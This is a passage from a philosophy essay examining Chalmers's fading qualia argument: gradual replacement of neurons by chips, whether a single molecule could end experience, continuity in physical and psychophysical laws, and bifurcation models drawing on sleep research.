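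At the talk, Chalmers gave a reply based on a passage near the end of *The Conscious Mind*. Neurons are noisy, so a living neuron's output on a given occasion could have fallen anywhere within a certain range, and a replacement only has to produce some output in that range. Godfrey-Smith answers that Chalmers is considering only one operation at a time. Neurons change through their own activity and don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. These changes build up, so a replacement whose output falls within the range on each occasion might still drift away from what the neuron would have done.

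But drift takes time, and Chalmers says, in answer to a different worry, that his argument requires the systems to be isomorphic for only a few seconds. Cao accepts that we may be able to ignore a neuron's capacity to change itself if a duplicate has to match for only hundreds of milliseconds, although she adds that self-modification may matter to adaptation and stability even over shorter periods. The long-term effects that Godfrey-Smith emphasizes are therefore weaker evidence against Chalmers's series than against an artificial brain that has to last a lifetime.

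Other difficulties would arise within a few seconds. Cao argues that the brain's metabolism is bound up with its information processing, so a neuron's replacement would have to do many jobs at once. She would count changes inside a neuron among its outputs, since they affect how it responds later. Speed matters too, because the role of a mental state often depends on how quickly it follows one event and leads to another. Simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. She thinks the laws of nature might rule out some simulations in the time and space available, even if a computer could perform them in principle.

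In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel give further examples. A cell membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond differently to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes through membranes and affects structures inside other cells. Blood flow and glial cells also influence what neurons do. Pober and Schwitzgebel conclude that probably only another biological neuron could match a neuron's output exactly. They still think consciousness can occur in very different materials. In their view, these difficulties suggest only that an experience like ours might need a brain like ours, and leave open whether other kinds of beings could have other kinds of experience.

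If these arguments are right, they are also a problem for the synapse-by-synapse handover. A chip that controlled a neuron's synapses would not automatically release the right amount of nitric oxide. Godfrey-Smith also quotes Block on gap junctions, direct openings between neurons through which many types of molecules can flow. The chip would have to supply these molecules and respond to the ones it received.

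It is harder to say how much of this detail a replacement must preserve to produce a few seconds of ordinary behaviour. A chip would need to simulate individual proteins only if a simpler calculation gave the wrong output, and we can't tell whether it would from the computing power needed to simulate them. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, but has doubts about reproducing everything a typical brain does.

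Small mismatches would not help Chalmers's opponents much anyway. Chalmers suggests that a similar argument might show that systems with only roughly our organization are conscious too. We would gradually change a person's organization while keeping her rational and most of her beliefs about her experience intact. A system that answers a millisecond late still says that the uniforms are bright red and, if beliefs are functional states, still believes it. If its experience has faded to pink, it is almost as mistaken as Joe. Opponents could avoid this result only if the differences grew until they changed what the system believed about its experience. Godfrey-Smith says that experience might change "First a little, then a lot", but he does not estimate how much a system's judgments would change along the way.

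### When the intermediate cases are impossible

Chalmers's general answer to doubts about feasibility is that organizational invariance concerns only isomorphs, so it may be true even if no isomorph of a brain can be made of silicon. Mogensen and Cao agree that the principle is compatible with the view that only biological systems could be isomorphs of a human brain.

*The Limits of Artificial Consciousness*, an essay written for a university philosophy course, objects that the principle would then be trivial, amounting to the claim that people with identically structured brains in identical states have identical experiences. The objection goes too far, because the principle would still cover any biological isomorph that differed from us in chemical details. But we could conclude far less from it about machines than Chalmers intended.

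But if Robot is possible and the systems between him and the original person are not, organizational invariance would apply to Robot, but we could no longer support it through a series of small changes. Nothing like Joe could exist, and no single replacement could end rich experience, because the laws of nature would not permit the replacements. An opponent could then deny that Robot is conscious without accepting either of the consequences that Chalmers finds so implausible. His argument would therefore suffer more if the intermediate cases were impossible than if Robot were.

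Chalmers considers a version of this problem in which the brain lacks room for the chips' transducers and effectors. He replies that a few seconds' worth of chemicals would take up little space, and that we could always imagine a larger system. The first reply works well enough for the store of chemicals at a synapse. Enlarging the system is harder while part of it is alive. The molecules would stay the same size, so they would take longer to drift across a larger neuron, which would upset the timing the replacement is supposed to preserve.

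Chalmers also says that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems. He thinks it would be arbitrary for his opponent to accept organizational invariance for those pairs and reject it for all others. This is a reasonable challenge if the possible pairs include very different materials. Inside a neuron, though, the easiest replacements seem to be those that swap a molecule for a very similar one. A series of such replacements would connect two brains made of similar material. A biological theorist thinks this similarity is what matters to experience, so she can accept that these two brains have the same experiences, and refuse to say the same of Robot, without being arbitrary.

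Chalmers's replies therefore don't show that we could replace a neuron one molecule at a time. If we couldn't, he would have to give up the remark about a few molecules, but sudden loss would still mean that replacing a single neuron could end a whole field of experience. If no system could exist between the 500th replacement and the 501st, his opponent could say that experience depends smoothly on the amount of living tissue and that no possible system falls on the steep part of the curve. Her view would then involve no jump in the law and nobody like Joe.

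To defend this position, she would have to show that the chip couldn't take over the neuron's connections one at a time. The biological arguments don't show this on their own. They suggest that a chip couldn't do a neuron's work at all, in which case the series fails at the first neuron, not the 501st. If a chip can do all of a neuron's work, it is hard to see why it couldn't do half while the neuron did the rest.

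## Whether one molecule can make the difference

If consciousness still vanishes at a single step however finely we divide the neuron's replacement, then swapping a few molecules, or even one, ends everything the person at the basketball game sees, hears and feels. A natural reason to find this absurd is that a molecule is far too small and simple to carry consciousness. Chalmers says only that such a loss is very implausible before we look at any evidence, but his remark about a few molecules is probably persuasive partly because of this reason. Whether the reason is a good one depends on what "carry" means.

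### Four meanings of "carry"

The claim that a molecule carries consciousness could mean that the molecule itself is conscious. It could also mean that the molecule is sufficient for consciousness, so that experience would occur whatever surrounded the molecule. It could mean only that the molecule is necessary given the rest of the system, so that there is experience with the molecule in place and none with its substitute. Or it could mean that the molecule contributes part of the experience, and that this part disappears with it.

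Suppose replacing a single molecule ends consciousness all at once. Then two systems differ only in that molecule, but the first has rich experience and the second has none. The original molecule is therefore necessary for experience if the rest of the system stays the same. It doesn't follow that the molecule is itself conscious or that it could produce experience on its own. Putting it back would restore the experience, but only because the rest of the brain is there too.

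Sudden loss also doesn't give each molecule a share of the experience. In the invented brain of a billion molecules, the jump came when half of the 501st neuron had been replaced, so the first 500,499,999 replacements removed nothing and the next removed all the experience. It is more sensible to say that, on this view, experience doesn't divide into shares. Crediting each molecule with whatever experience disappears when we replace it would give that one molecule all of it. If experience fades evenly, each molecule does have a share, one billionth of the whole.

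Chalmers relies on a similar distinction when he extends his series to homunculi like those in Cuda's version. He imagines them each taking on more tasks and keeping written records of each component's state, until a single homunculus does everything. He thinks this system would still have experiences, but that we shouldn't expect the homunculus to have them, because it is only a "causal facilitator", even though the system would stop without it. If a person can be necessary for an experience without being its subject, so can a molecule.

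In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel remarks that consciousness belongs to large assemblies of neurons. This is a good reason to deny that any one molecule is conscious or sufficient for consciousness, but a weaker reason to deny that one could ever be necessary given everything else. If an assembly must reach a certain size to be conscious, one that is only just large enough would become too small if it lost a member.

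### A vote and a rope

Suppose a committee of 101 people passes a motion by 51 votes to 50. Each of the 51 supporters was decisive, because the motion would have failed 50 to 51 if she had voted against it. But no single supporter is the majority, and none could have passed the motion alone, so there is no point in searching among the 51 for the one who carried it.

If the vote had been 60 to 41, no single voter would have been decisive, even though each supporter would have voted in the same way. Likewise, a molecule might make no difference in an intact brain but be decisive in one that is half artificial.

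In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides describes a delicate Chinese vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one fibre, or even one molecule, at a time. At some point the rope fails and the vase smashes. Aides uses this, along with an example about light knocking electrons out of metal, to dispute what Chalmers says about discontinuity in nature. The rope also shows that removing one molecule can make the difference even though no molecule could hold up the vase alone. Just before the last cut, all the remaining molecules were holding it up together, and the one whose removal brought it down need not have been any stronger than its neighbours.

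### The order of replacement

It also matters which order we replace the molecules in. Take a system with only five parts, A to E, and suppose that experience ends at the third replacement, whichever parts we have replaced by then. Here are five of the possible orders:

| Order of replacement | Critical part |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | C |
| A, C, B, D, E | B |
| B, C, A, E, D | A |
| E, A, D, B, C | D |
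| C, D, E, A, B | E |

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Part C is critical when it comes third, and the other four parts can then fill the remaining places in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Each of the other parts is also critical in 24 of the 120 orders.

In the first order in the table, experience ends when we replace C, but what the experience depended on wasn't stored in C. Replacing D at that point instead would also have ended it. And if we leave the artificial C in place and put the original A back, experience returns, because only two parts are then artificial.

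The same reasoning applies to the brain of a billion molecules if the number replaced is all that matters. Just before the critical step, 499,500,001 original molecules remain, and replacing any one of them would end the experience. Each molecule is the critical one in one billionth of the possible replacement orders. One molecule seems special only if we consider a single order and ignore the rest.

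A biological theorist may well think that it matters which parts are replaced as well as how many, since a protein in a neuron's membrane seems more important than a molecule of water. Suppose that A counts as two parts and each of the others as one, and that experience ends when the total replaced reaches three. A is now critical if it comes second or third, which happens in 48 of the 120 orders, and each of the others is critical in 18. Game theorists measure a committee member's power in the same way, by counting the orders in which her vote decides the outcome. A has become more important, but a different part is critical in 72 of the 120 orders.

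A would be special in the way that sounds absurd only if it were critical in all 120 orders. The system would then be conscious with A original and everything else artificial, and unconscious with A artificial and everything else original. If A were one molecule in a human brain, this would be a very strange theory, and we could fairly describe it as the theory that a molecule carries consciousness. But sudden loss doesn't require this, because a given series would have a critical molecule even if other molecules were critical in all the other orders.

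### What the vote and the rope leave out

Someone who defends Chalmers's argument can accept all this and still object to the comparisons, because in both cases the parts and the way they fit together explain the outcome. One vote can decide the result because a majority is just more than half of the votes, and once we have counted them there is nothing left to explain. The rope breaks because each cut puts more load on the fibres that remain. Aides notes that it may give way at any moment between two cuts, as we would expect if the overloaded fibres snap one after another.

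Every step in the replacement series preserves function, so the remaining parts carry no extra load, and replacing the last molecule can't end experience by setting off a larger change elsewhere in the brain. At most, it might set off a change inside its own neuron that doesn't affect the neuron's output. A change in one neuron would then end a whole field of experience, which is the result that already seemed implausible.

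The example of the vote is harder to dismiss, because the deciding vote doesn't act through forces either. The motion passes as soon as it has enough votes, with no chain of events in between. An opponent of Chalmers could say that a brain is conscious when it has enough living tissue organized in the right way, and that one molecule can make the difference between enough and too little.

However, one vote can do this only because "majority" means a certain number of votes. If "conscious" meant having a certain amount of living tissue, the critical step would change only what we call the system, just as a person becomes a legal adult at midnight on a birthday without feeling any different. But sudden loss is supposed to be a real change, in which a throbbing headache is there in one case and gone in the next. The vote is a closer analogy for an opponent who thinks that a headache is identical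 with some biological state, but she would still have to say which state it is and why a state that differs from it by one molecule isn't a headache too. Otherwise she needs a psychophysical law with a threshold.

This reply shows that the vote and the rope don't make sudden loss plausible. But it doesn't show that a molecule is too small to carry consciousness, and part of it has little to do with size. Anyone who thinks Robot is unconscious believes that experience would end if we replaced the whole brain at once, even though function would again stay the same and no larger change would follow. She already accepts that material can matter without affecting what the parts do. If that is absurd, it is an objection to her whole view, including the version on which experience fades. Sudden loss faces the extra difficulty that so much experience disappears with so little material.

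### Small causes with large effects in real brains

A very small event can sometimes affect what a person or an animal perceives. Rods, the cells in the eye that work in dim light, can respond to a single photon, the smallest unit of light. The photon changes the shape of one pigment molecule, and the cell turns this change into an electrical signal. *Testing the limits of human vision with quantum states of light* (Holmes, Victora and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1942 experiment in which observers reported whether they had seen flashes averaging between 50 and 400 photons. Most of the light never reached a rod, and the experimenters estimated that an observer needed to detect only five to seven photons to see a flash. Since these photons were spread over about 500 rods, each rod that responded had probably detected just one.

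Finding out whether a person can detect one photon is much harder. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, tested three men in their twenties who had spent over half an hour getting used to the dark. On each trial a subject heard two sounds about 0.8 seconds apart. A photon might arrive with one of them, and he had to say which, then rate his confidence from 1 to 3. The light source produced photons in pairs. A camera caught one while the other went towards the eye, so the experimenters could pick out the trials in which the source had very probably produced exactly one pair.

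Of 30,767 trials, 2,420 passed this test, and the subjects chose correctly in 51.6 per cent of them, where guessing would give 50. A result at least this good would occur by chance about 5.5 per cent of the time, which just misses the usual standard of 5 per cent. In the 242 trials with the highest confidence rating, the subjects were right 60 per cent of the time, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. We should expect a small overall effect, because most photons were lost on the way. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6 per cent of the selected trials produced a signal in the retina, so even an ideal observer would have scored about 53 per cent.

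Researchers still disagree about this result. Holmes, Wang and Kwiat (2017), in *Correspondence*, argued that the experiment had too little statistical power and that its results contradicted one another. They withdrew the criticism in 2018, after referees pointed out that it relied on uncertain estimates, and said they considered the experiment the best evidence so far. Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, are more sceptical. They found that five people could tell two dim flashes apart even when the difference between them was too small for the same people to detect as a flash in darkness. We would expect this if the visual system discards its weakest signals to remove noise. They used this finding and recordings from primate retinas to develop a model in which at least two photon responses must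 coincide within a group of about 2,000 rods. They also report that people did no better than chance in the team's own near-identical single-photon experiment, then unpublished.

Even if Kilpeläinen and colleagues are right, one molecule could make a difference to what someone sees. If a signal needs two photons and one pigment molecule has just absorbed the first, another can trigger the signal by absorbing the second, though neither molecule would be enough by itself.

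There is also evidence that a single neuron can affect behaviour. In experiments described in *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour*, rats first learned to report electrical stimulation of the cortex by licking. Once they could report weak currents, which still activate many cells, the experimenters mixed in trials that stimulated only one neuron. According to *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (Knauer and Stüttgen, 2019), when one neuron was made to fire about 14 electrical pulses, the rat could detect the effect in about 5 per cent of trials. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells, had stronger effects than excitatory ones.

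Activity in a single cell is usually not enough for an animal to detect. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* describes experiments with six mice, which suggest that an animal needs about 14 active neurons to begin detecting them and that performance levels off at about 37. These averages may hide some unusual cells, though. In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) conclude that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron can improve a rat's detection of a touch on its whiskers.

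A single neuron presumably has these effects by influencing others. Knauer and Stüttgen stimulated 17 neurons, one at a time, in two anaesthetized rats and recorded the activity of 630 nearby units. Fifty of them showed a change in firing rate, compared with about 32 expected by chance. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* (Bernardi, Doron and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated network of 2,600 neurons, one of which was stimulated. A second circuit could detect the stimulation much as rats did in experiments, if it responded to changes in the network's activity and not just to the overall level.

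These experiments compare what happens with and without an event, such as the arrival of a photon or extra pulses from a neuron, whereas the replacement series compares two parts that do the same thing. If a chip replaced the rat's neuron and fired the same 14 pulses, the neighbouring cells would receive the same signals and the rat would lick just as often. Similarly, an artificial rod would pass on the signal from a photon as a living one does. If replacing a molecule did set off a change that spread through the brain and altered the person's behaviour, the new system would no longer be a functional isomorph of the old one, so it would not belong in Chalmers's series.

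The subjects were also conscious with or without the photon or the extra pulses, which at most changed whether they perceived a faint flash or a touch. So the experiments support the idea that something tiny can be decisive, but they don't help an opponent who must claim that one molecule can end all experience without amplification.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

When people say that one molecule can't make the difference, they may mean either of two things. The weak claim is that replacing one molecule can't remove a rich field of experience. The strong claim is that it can't take a system from some experience, however faint, to none.

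A sudden loss of consciousness when a single molecule is replaced conflicts with both claims. Gradual fading conflicts only with the strong claim, because even if each replacement removes very little consciousness, one of them removes the last of it.

The strong claim also causes trouble outside the replacement series. Imagine a row of patients who are alike except that each has one more molecule of an anaesthetic in the blood than the patient before. The first is wide awake and the last is unconscious. If each patient is either conscious or not, there must be two neighbours who differ by one molecule, one of them conscious and the other not. The molecules are all alike, so no one thinks that this particular one has a special power over the mind. Yet if the strong claim applies here too, no such pair exists, and it follows that the anaesthetic doesn't work. This is a sorites paradox, and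 concluding that silicon is conscious would not resolve it.

We can test which claim makes the idea seem absurd by imagining that the person's experience has already dwindled to a barely noticeable grey before the critical molecule is replaced. If it still seems absurd that one molecule could end the experience, we are relying on the strong claim, which counts just as much against fading. If the absurdity mostly disappears, we were objecting to the size of the loss, and so relying on the weak claim.

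Only the weak claim gives us a reason to reject sudden loss in particular. It doesn't follow from the fact that a molecule isn't conscious and can't produce consciousness by itself, because such a molecule could still be decisive. To support the weak claim, we would need a reason to think that a tiny physical difference can make only a small difference to experience when nothing amplifies it.

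## Whether laws of nature contain such jumps

Chalmers expects small physical differences to make only small differences to experience because of how known physical laws work. In a note to his 1995 paper, he says that in all known fundamental laws one magnitude depends continuously on another, and that "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity". A sudden loss of consciousness would therefore require a brute discontinuity in a fundamental law, unlike anything in physics.

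In the note, Chalmers considers an objection from nonlinear dynamics, the study of systems whose responses are not proportional to their causes. In such systems, a small change in one magnitude can produce a large change in another. He replies that the dependence is still continuous, so the second magnitude takes intermediate values in intermediate cases, and the comparison leads back to fading qualia. He adds that this sensitivity generally comes from many gradual dependencies acting together.

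### What continuity requires

One quantity depends continuously on another if we can keep changes in the first as small as we like by keeping changes in the second small enough. Suppose the pressure in a boiler depends continuously on its temperature, and its temperature depends continuously on the setting of a gas valve. We can keep the change in pressure as small as we like by keeping the change in temperature small enough, and we can do that by turning the valve only slightly. So the pressure depends continuously on the valve setting. The same reasoning applies to a chain of any finite length, and to this extent Chalmers is right about compounding.

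An infinite chain of continuous steps can produce a jump. When a number from 0 to 1 is raised to any particular power, the result depends continuously on the starting number. But as the power grows without limit, the result tends to 0 for every starting number below 1 and stays at 1 if the starting number is exactly 1. Even 0.999 shrinks to about 0.00005 at the ten-thousandth power. Many of the jumps in physics textbooks arise this way, because physicists treat a very large number of particles, or a very long time, as infinite.

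The premise is also awkward to apply to a count of neurons. The 1996 version of the note, which Aides and Mogensen both quote, concerns dependence on "another continuous magnitude", and the number of neurons in a brain can't change by less than one. To apply it, we have to suppose that experience depends on something that varies continuously, such as the share of its work that a neuron still does. Even then, continuity alone doesn't limit how much experience one small replacement could remove, as the steep curve for the invented brain of a billion molecules showed.

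### The photoelectric threshold

Aides offers the photoelectric effect as a counterexample. Light can knock electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is above a threshold. Frequency varies continuously, but an electron either leaves the metal or stays, so Aides thinks this is arguably a case where continuous change produces a discontinuity.

Each photon has an energy equal to Planck's constant h times the light's frequency f. An electron needs at least a certain energy, φ, to escape from a cold metal, and Einstein's equation gives the greatest kinetic energy K it can have once it is out:

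K = hf − φ

Suppose φ is 2.3 electronvolts, roughly the value for sodium. A photon of 2.2 electronvolts frees no electrons. A photon of 2.31 electronvolts can free an electron and leave it with at most 0.01 electronvolts, and a photon of 2.301 leaves at most 0.001. This maximum energy rises from zero without a jump. So does the current, if we slowly raise the frequency and keep the number of photons per second the same. In a warm metal, a few electrons escape even below the threshold, because heat has already given them extra energy.

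Electron emission begins at a definite frequency, at least in an ideally cold metal, but it starts out small. This is like the end of a fade, where there is a last conscious case but very little experience left to lose. Only the individual electron comes all at once, because it can't leave in parts. The rope that Aides also mentions breaks quickly, but the vase still passes through every height as it falls.

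### Phase transitions

Boiling seems a better example of a jump. At ordinary pressure, water just below 100 °C is about 1,600 times as dense as steam just above it, so density jumps as we raise the temperature. But density falls gradually as we add heat, because turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes about 2,260 kilojoules, and the water passes through every mixture of liquid and steam as it absorbs them.

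Even the jump with temperature is exact only in an idealized system with infinitely many molecules. In statistical mechanics, the average density depends on the probabilities of all the possible arrangements of the molecules. These probabilities vary smoothly with temperature, so for a finite number of molecules the average does too. The idealization is still extremely accurate. In a simplified model in which a kilogram of water is always either all liquid or all steam, nearly the whole change in average density happens within about 10⁻²³ of a degree.

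In that simplified model, the average density takes every intermediate value, but the water itself is always either all liquid or all steam. At the midpoint, it spends half the time in each state. (Real water boils in parts, so it does pass through mixtures.) A quantity in a law can therefore vary continuously even though the things it describes are all-or-nothing, if the quantity is an average or a probability. When Chalmers infers faded experience from continuous dependence, he assumes that the law concerns how rich each system's experience is, not how likely the system is to have any.

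### Quantum events

Some physical laws concern probabilities. The electron in a hydrogen atom has a lowest energy level of −13.6 electronvolts and a next level of −3.4, with no levels in between. When the atom drops from the higher level to the lower, it emits a photon of 10.2 electronvolts. Quantum mechanics also allows states in which the atom has no definite energy, only a certain probability of being found at each level. Under the Schrödinger equation, the theory's basic law of change, these probabilities shift continuously, even though the drop looks like a jump in energy.

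Physicists disagree about whether anything really jumps. In collapse theories, the quantum state sometimes changes abruptly and at random, whereas in the many-worlds interpretation it never does. If collapse is real, some changes in nature are sudden over time, but the law governing them is still continuous, because the chance of each outcome depends continuously on the state beforehand.

An opponent of Chalmers could propose a psychophysical law with this structure. The law would fix only the chance that a system is conscious, and that chance would fall smoothly from 1 to 0 as chips replace neurons. Every conscious system in the series would have experience as rich as the original person's, so none would have faded experience like Joe's. The law would also contain no discontinuity.

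If the chance of experience is 50 per cent halfway along the series, the proposal implies that one of two physically identical brains at that point could see the basketball game while the other experienced nothing. This fits poorly with the biological theorist's view that the right tissue produces experience, because whether the tissue did so would often be a matter of chance. Nothing we know about brains suggests such a law. Still, the proposal shows that someone can accept that fundamental laws are continuous and deny that experience ever fades.

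### A smooth equation with a tipping point

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, use nonlinear dynamics against Chalmers in a different way. They think philosophers too often assume that a high-level phenomenon can change abruptly only if the low-level phenomena it depends on do. They accept this for the moment-to-moment behaviour of a system with continuous equations. But such a system usually spends most of its time near a stable rest state, one it returns to after a small disturbance. An infinitesimal change in a low-level magnitude can abruptly change the system's stable rest states.

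In their example, as Mogensen reports it, H measures the vividness of a person's experience and obeys the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

The left side is the rate at which vividness changes, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain. Since L can be negative, we should think of it as a shifted and rescaled neuron count.

At a rest state the rate is zero, so H(L + H² − H⁴) = 0. Either H is 0, or H⁴ − H² − L = 0. The second equation is quadratic in H², which gives

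H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2

If L is below −1/4, the number under the root is negative, so H = 0 is the only rest state. The table gives the rest states above zero for some values of L.

| L | Upper rest state | Lower rest state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | none |
| 0 | 1.00 | none |
| −0.16 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | none | none |

Suppose that L is −0.16. If H starts at 0.7, the equation gives a rate of about 0.06, so vividness rises towards 0.89. If H starts at 1, the rate is −0.16 and vividness falls towards 0.89. If H starts at 0.3, the rate is about −0.02 and vividness falls towards zero. The upper rest state and zero are both stable, and the lower rest state separates the starting values that lead to each. As L decreases, the upper and lower rest states move towards each other, meet at about 0.71 when L reaches −1/4, and disappear. Mathematicians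 call a change in the number or stability of rest states a bifurcation. Sebastián and Martínez conclude that just past this point the system falls "off a cliff" and experience ceases.

### How the fall would go

Mogensen objects that H still moves continuously from its positive value to zero, and that without further assumptions we can't say whether it moves quickly or slowly. The equation supports both points. Suppose that replacing all hundred billion neurons would lower L by 1, so that each replacement lowers it by a hundred-billionth, and that H is at rest just before the critical step. Just past the tipping point, H falls at a rate of almost zero, so it would stay near 0.71 for at least half a million units of time. It would then take about 18 units to go from 0.63 to 0.1.

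The duration in seconds depends on how long a unit of time is. When L is 0, a small disturbance around H = 1 shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in half a unit. If that took a tenth of a second, the person would keep her reduced experience for more than a day after the critical replacement, then lose most of it over about four seconds. Random disturbances could shorten the wait, but they wouldn't remove the intermediate values. For those few seconds her experience would be badly faded while she remained a functional isomorph of the original person, and Chalmers needs his systems to be isomorphs for only a few seconds.

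Longer-lasting fading may occur earlier in the series. If the intact brain has an L of 2, its vividness is 1.41 and falls by half before the tipping point. A system just short of that point could stay at half the original vividness for years while insisting that nothing had changed. Sebastián and Martínez could avoid this by placing the intact brain close to the tipping point. If the brain starts at an L of −0.24, its vividness drops by only about 9 per cent before collapsing.

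Mogensen also says that only the stability of certain values of H changes discontinuously in the model, and that stability is arguably not a magnitude. This reply is less convincing, because the vividness at which the system eventually settles is a magnitude, in the same units as H, and it jumps from 0.71 to 0. However, at any fixed time after we set L, even a year later, vividness depends continuously on L. The jump appears only when we let the time go to infinity, just as the exact jump in boiling water requires infinitely many molecules. Chalmers's claim about compounding still holds in its finite form, but it gives less protection than it seems to, because the settled state may be the one we care about.

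He also objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think experience obeys an equation like this, and say only that we shouldn't assume it doesn't. Pointing out a bare possibility would be enough to rebut a claimed proof, but it does much less to weaken an argument about plausibility.

### What L could measure

When neurons die or fall silent, the rest of the brain receives fewer signals, so it's natural to link vividness to the number of active neurons. In the replacement series, each chip is as active as the neuron it replaced, so no signals go missing. L would therefore have to link vividness to the number of living neurons rather than the number of active parts.

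H raises the same problem. If it stood for something that depends on signals, such as how strongly activity reverberates between brain regions, the replacements would leave it unchanged. It must therefore stand for experience itself, or for some process inside neurons that doesn't affect their output. Mogensen considers the suggestion that consciousness depends directly on stability, so that a system is conscious only while some variable is at a stable equilibrium. He points out that this variable couldn't be H, because any vividness above zero already involves experience, whether or not it is stable. He is also unsure what other variable would suddenly lose its stability as neural matter decreased while function stayed the same.

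If H is experience itself, how vivid a person's experience is now affects how vivid it will be next. When L is −0.16, two brains with the same number of living neurons can rest at different values of H, one at 0.89 and the other at 0, depending on their pasts.

Suppose that the patient's experience has gone and we reverse the critical step by putting the last neuron back. L rises just above −1/4 again, but zero is still a stable rest state, so her experience doesn't return. It would return only if we put back enough neurons to raise L above 0 and something then nudged H away from zero. Engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis. It removes Chalmers's worry about a field of experience blinking on and off as we flip a switch. But it also means that two brains with the same living tissue, in the same physical state, could differ in whether they are conscious. And if we built each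 system in the series from scratch instead of operating on one patient, the equation would determine which of them were conscious only once we specified H's starting value.

### Evidence from falling asleep

Sleep researchers had already used bifurcations in theoretical models of how we fall asleep, and there is now some evidence that one occurs. Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025), in *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, studied scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). They divided each recording into six-second stretches and calculated about 50 features of each, such as the strength of different frequencies. They then treated each stretch as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature, and measured its distance from the person's position just after falling asleep. They defined that position by the first continuous minute of stage N2, an early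 but definite stage of sleep.

In recordings from 1,011 people with an average age of 69, this distance stayed fairly steady until about ten minutes before sleep, then dropped sharply in the last few minutes. Li and colleagues fitted the average curve with an equation that ecologists use for overharvested resources:

ds/dt = rs(1 − s/K) − cs²/(s² + h²)

Here s is the distance from sleep; r, K and h are constants; and c grows steadily as the pressure towards sleep builds up. At a critical value of c, the stable waking state meets an unstable one and both disappear, as the two rest states of H do at L = −1/4. The supplementary notes to *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* compare this to bending a stick, which bends only a little under increasing force until it snaps.

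The equation accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the average curve and put the tipping point 4.5 minutes before sleep. It fitted individuals less closely, accounting for 69 per cent of the variation on average among 603 people who stayed asleep afterwards, with the tipping point about two minutes before sleep. The distance also became more variable, and more like its own recent values, in the minutes beforehand, as we would expect near a tipping point, where a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. The pattern appeared again in 36 younger people recorded over 267 nights, and the team could predict a person's tipping point on one night from a recording of another, with an average error of about 0.8 minutes. Li and colleagues didn't compare the equation with rival models, though, so another kind of equation might fit equally well.

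These results give more reason to take Sebastián and Martínez's type of equation seriously, since a similar equation may describe a real change in the brain. But they don't show that experience ends abruptly. In the older group, 71 per cent of people still counted as awake by the usual criteria when they reached the tipping point, and nobody asked them what they were experiencing. The measured distance also passes through intermediate values over several minutes.

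The brain's activity changes greatly as we fall asleep, and we stop responding to what happens around us. But in the replacement series the signals stay the same. If the original person would have fallen asleep in the third quarter of the game, Robot's chips would go through the same tipping point, or bifurcation, at the same moment. A bifurcation therefore happens in both of them or in neither, so it can't explain why one is conscious and the other isn't.

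### Whether laws about experience must be continuous

Aides also asks why a principle from physics should apply to experience. Chalmers himself holds that the physical facts alone would give us no reason to believe in experience, so it isn't clear how we could infer from them how experience disappears.

Instead of deducing anything about experience from physics, Chalmers can argue by induction that since every fundamental law we know is continuous, a fundamental law about experience probably is too. But the laws we know all connect physical magnitudes with one another, while a psychophysical law would connect them with experience. Such inductions have also failed within physics. The fundamental laws accepted before the twentieth century were deterministic, but most physicists later came to accept basic laws that determine only probabilities. The continuity of physical laws gives some support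 to Chalmers's expectation, but it would be rash to assume that psychophysical laws must be continuous too.

A preference for simple laws doesn't settle the question either. It favours an even fade, but a jump needs one fewer unexplained constant than a steep decline. Anyone who rejects the even fade therefore can't use the number of constants as a reason to prefer a steep decline to a jump.

The continuity premise also assumes that experience can vary continuously. In *Consciousness & Continuity*, Andrew Lee examines whether it does. He contrasts smooth experiences, such as seeing a cloudless sky or hearing a pitch gradually rise, with gappy ones, such as hearing C, then F sharp, then A flat. Lee argues that smooth experiences could be discrete, made up of separate values with nothing in between, even though we notice no gaps in them.

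Suppose a person hears a rising pitch, and only five pitches, numbered 1 to 5, are possible for her. If she hears 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 at successive moments, her experience is not continuous, but it has no gap because it skips no possible pitch. Lee calls this pattern contiguous, since neighbouring moments go with neighbouring pitches. If she hears 1, 4, 5, her experience is gappy because it skips 2 and 3. Lee concludes that introspection leaves open whether smooth experiences are continuous or discrete, and that it may even fit the discrete view better.

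Lee asks about the structure of experience, not the laws that connect it with the brain. But if he is right that experience could be discrete, the continuity premise is doubtful. When a magnitude varies smoothly over an unbroken range, anything that depends on it continuously must either stay constant or pass through a continuous range of values. Experience can't do the latter if it has only separate values. Any law by which experience changes with a smoothly varying physical magnitude would then contain jumps, including the law that relates a sound's frequency to how it seems to us.

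Chalmers could retreat to a weaker premise modelled on contiguity, that a small enough physical change never makes experience skip over possible values. This would allow tiny jumps everywhere but forbid a jump from experiencing a whole basketball game to experiencing nothing, provided there were a series of weaker and weaker experiences in between. Lee treats whether consciousness comes in degrees or is all-or-nothing as a separate question. If it's all-or-nothing, there might be nothing between having it and lacking it, however much a conscious person can see and hear.

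### A theory that predicts an abrupt change

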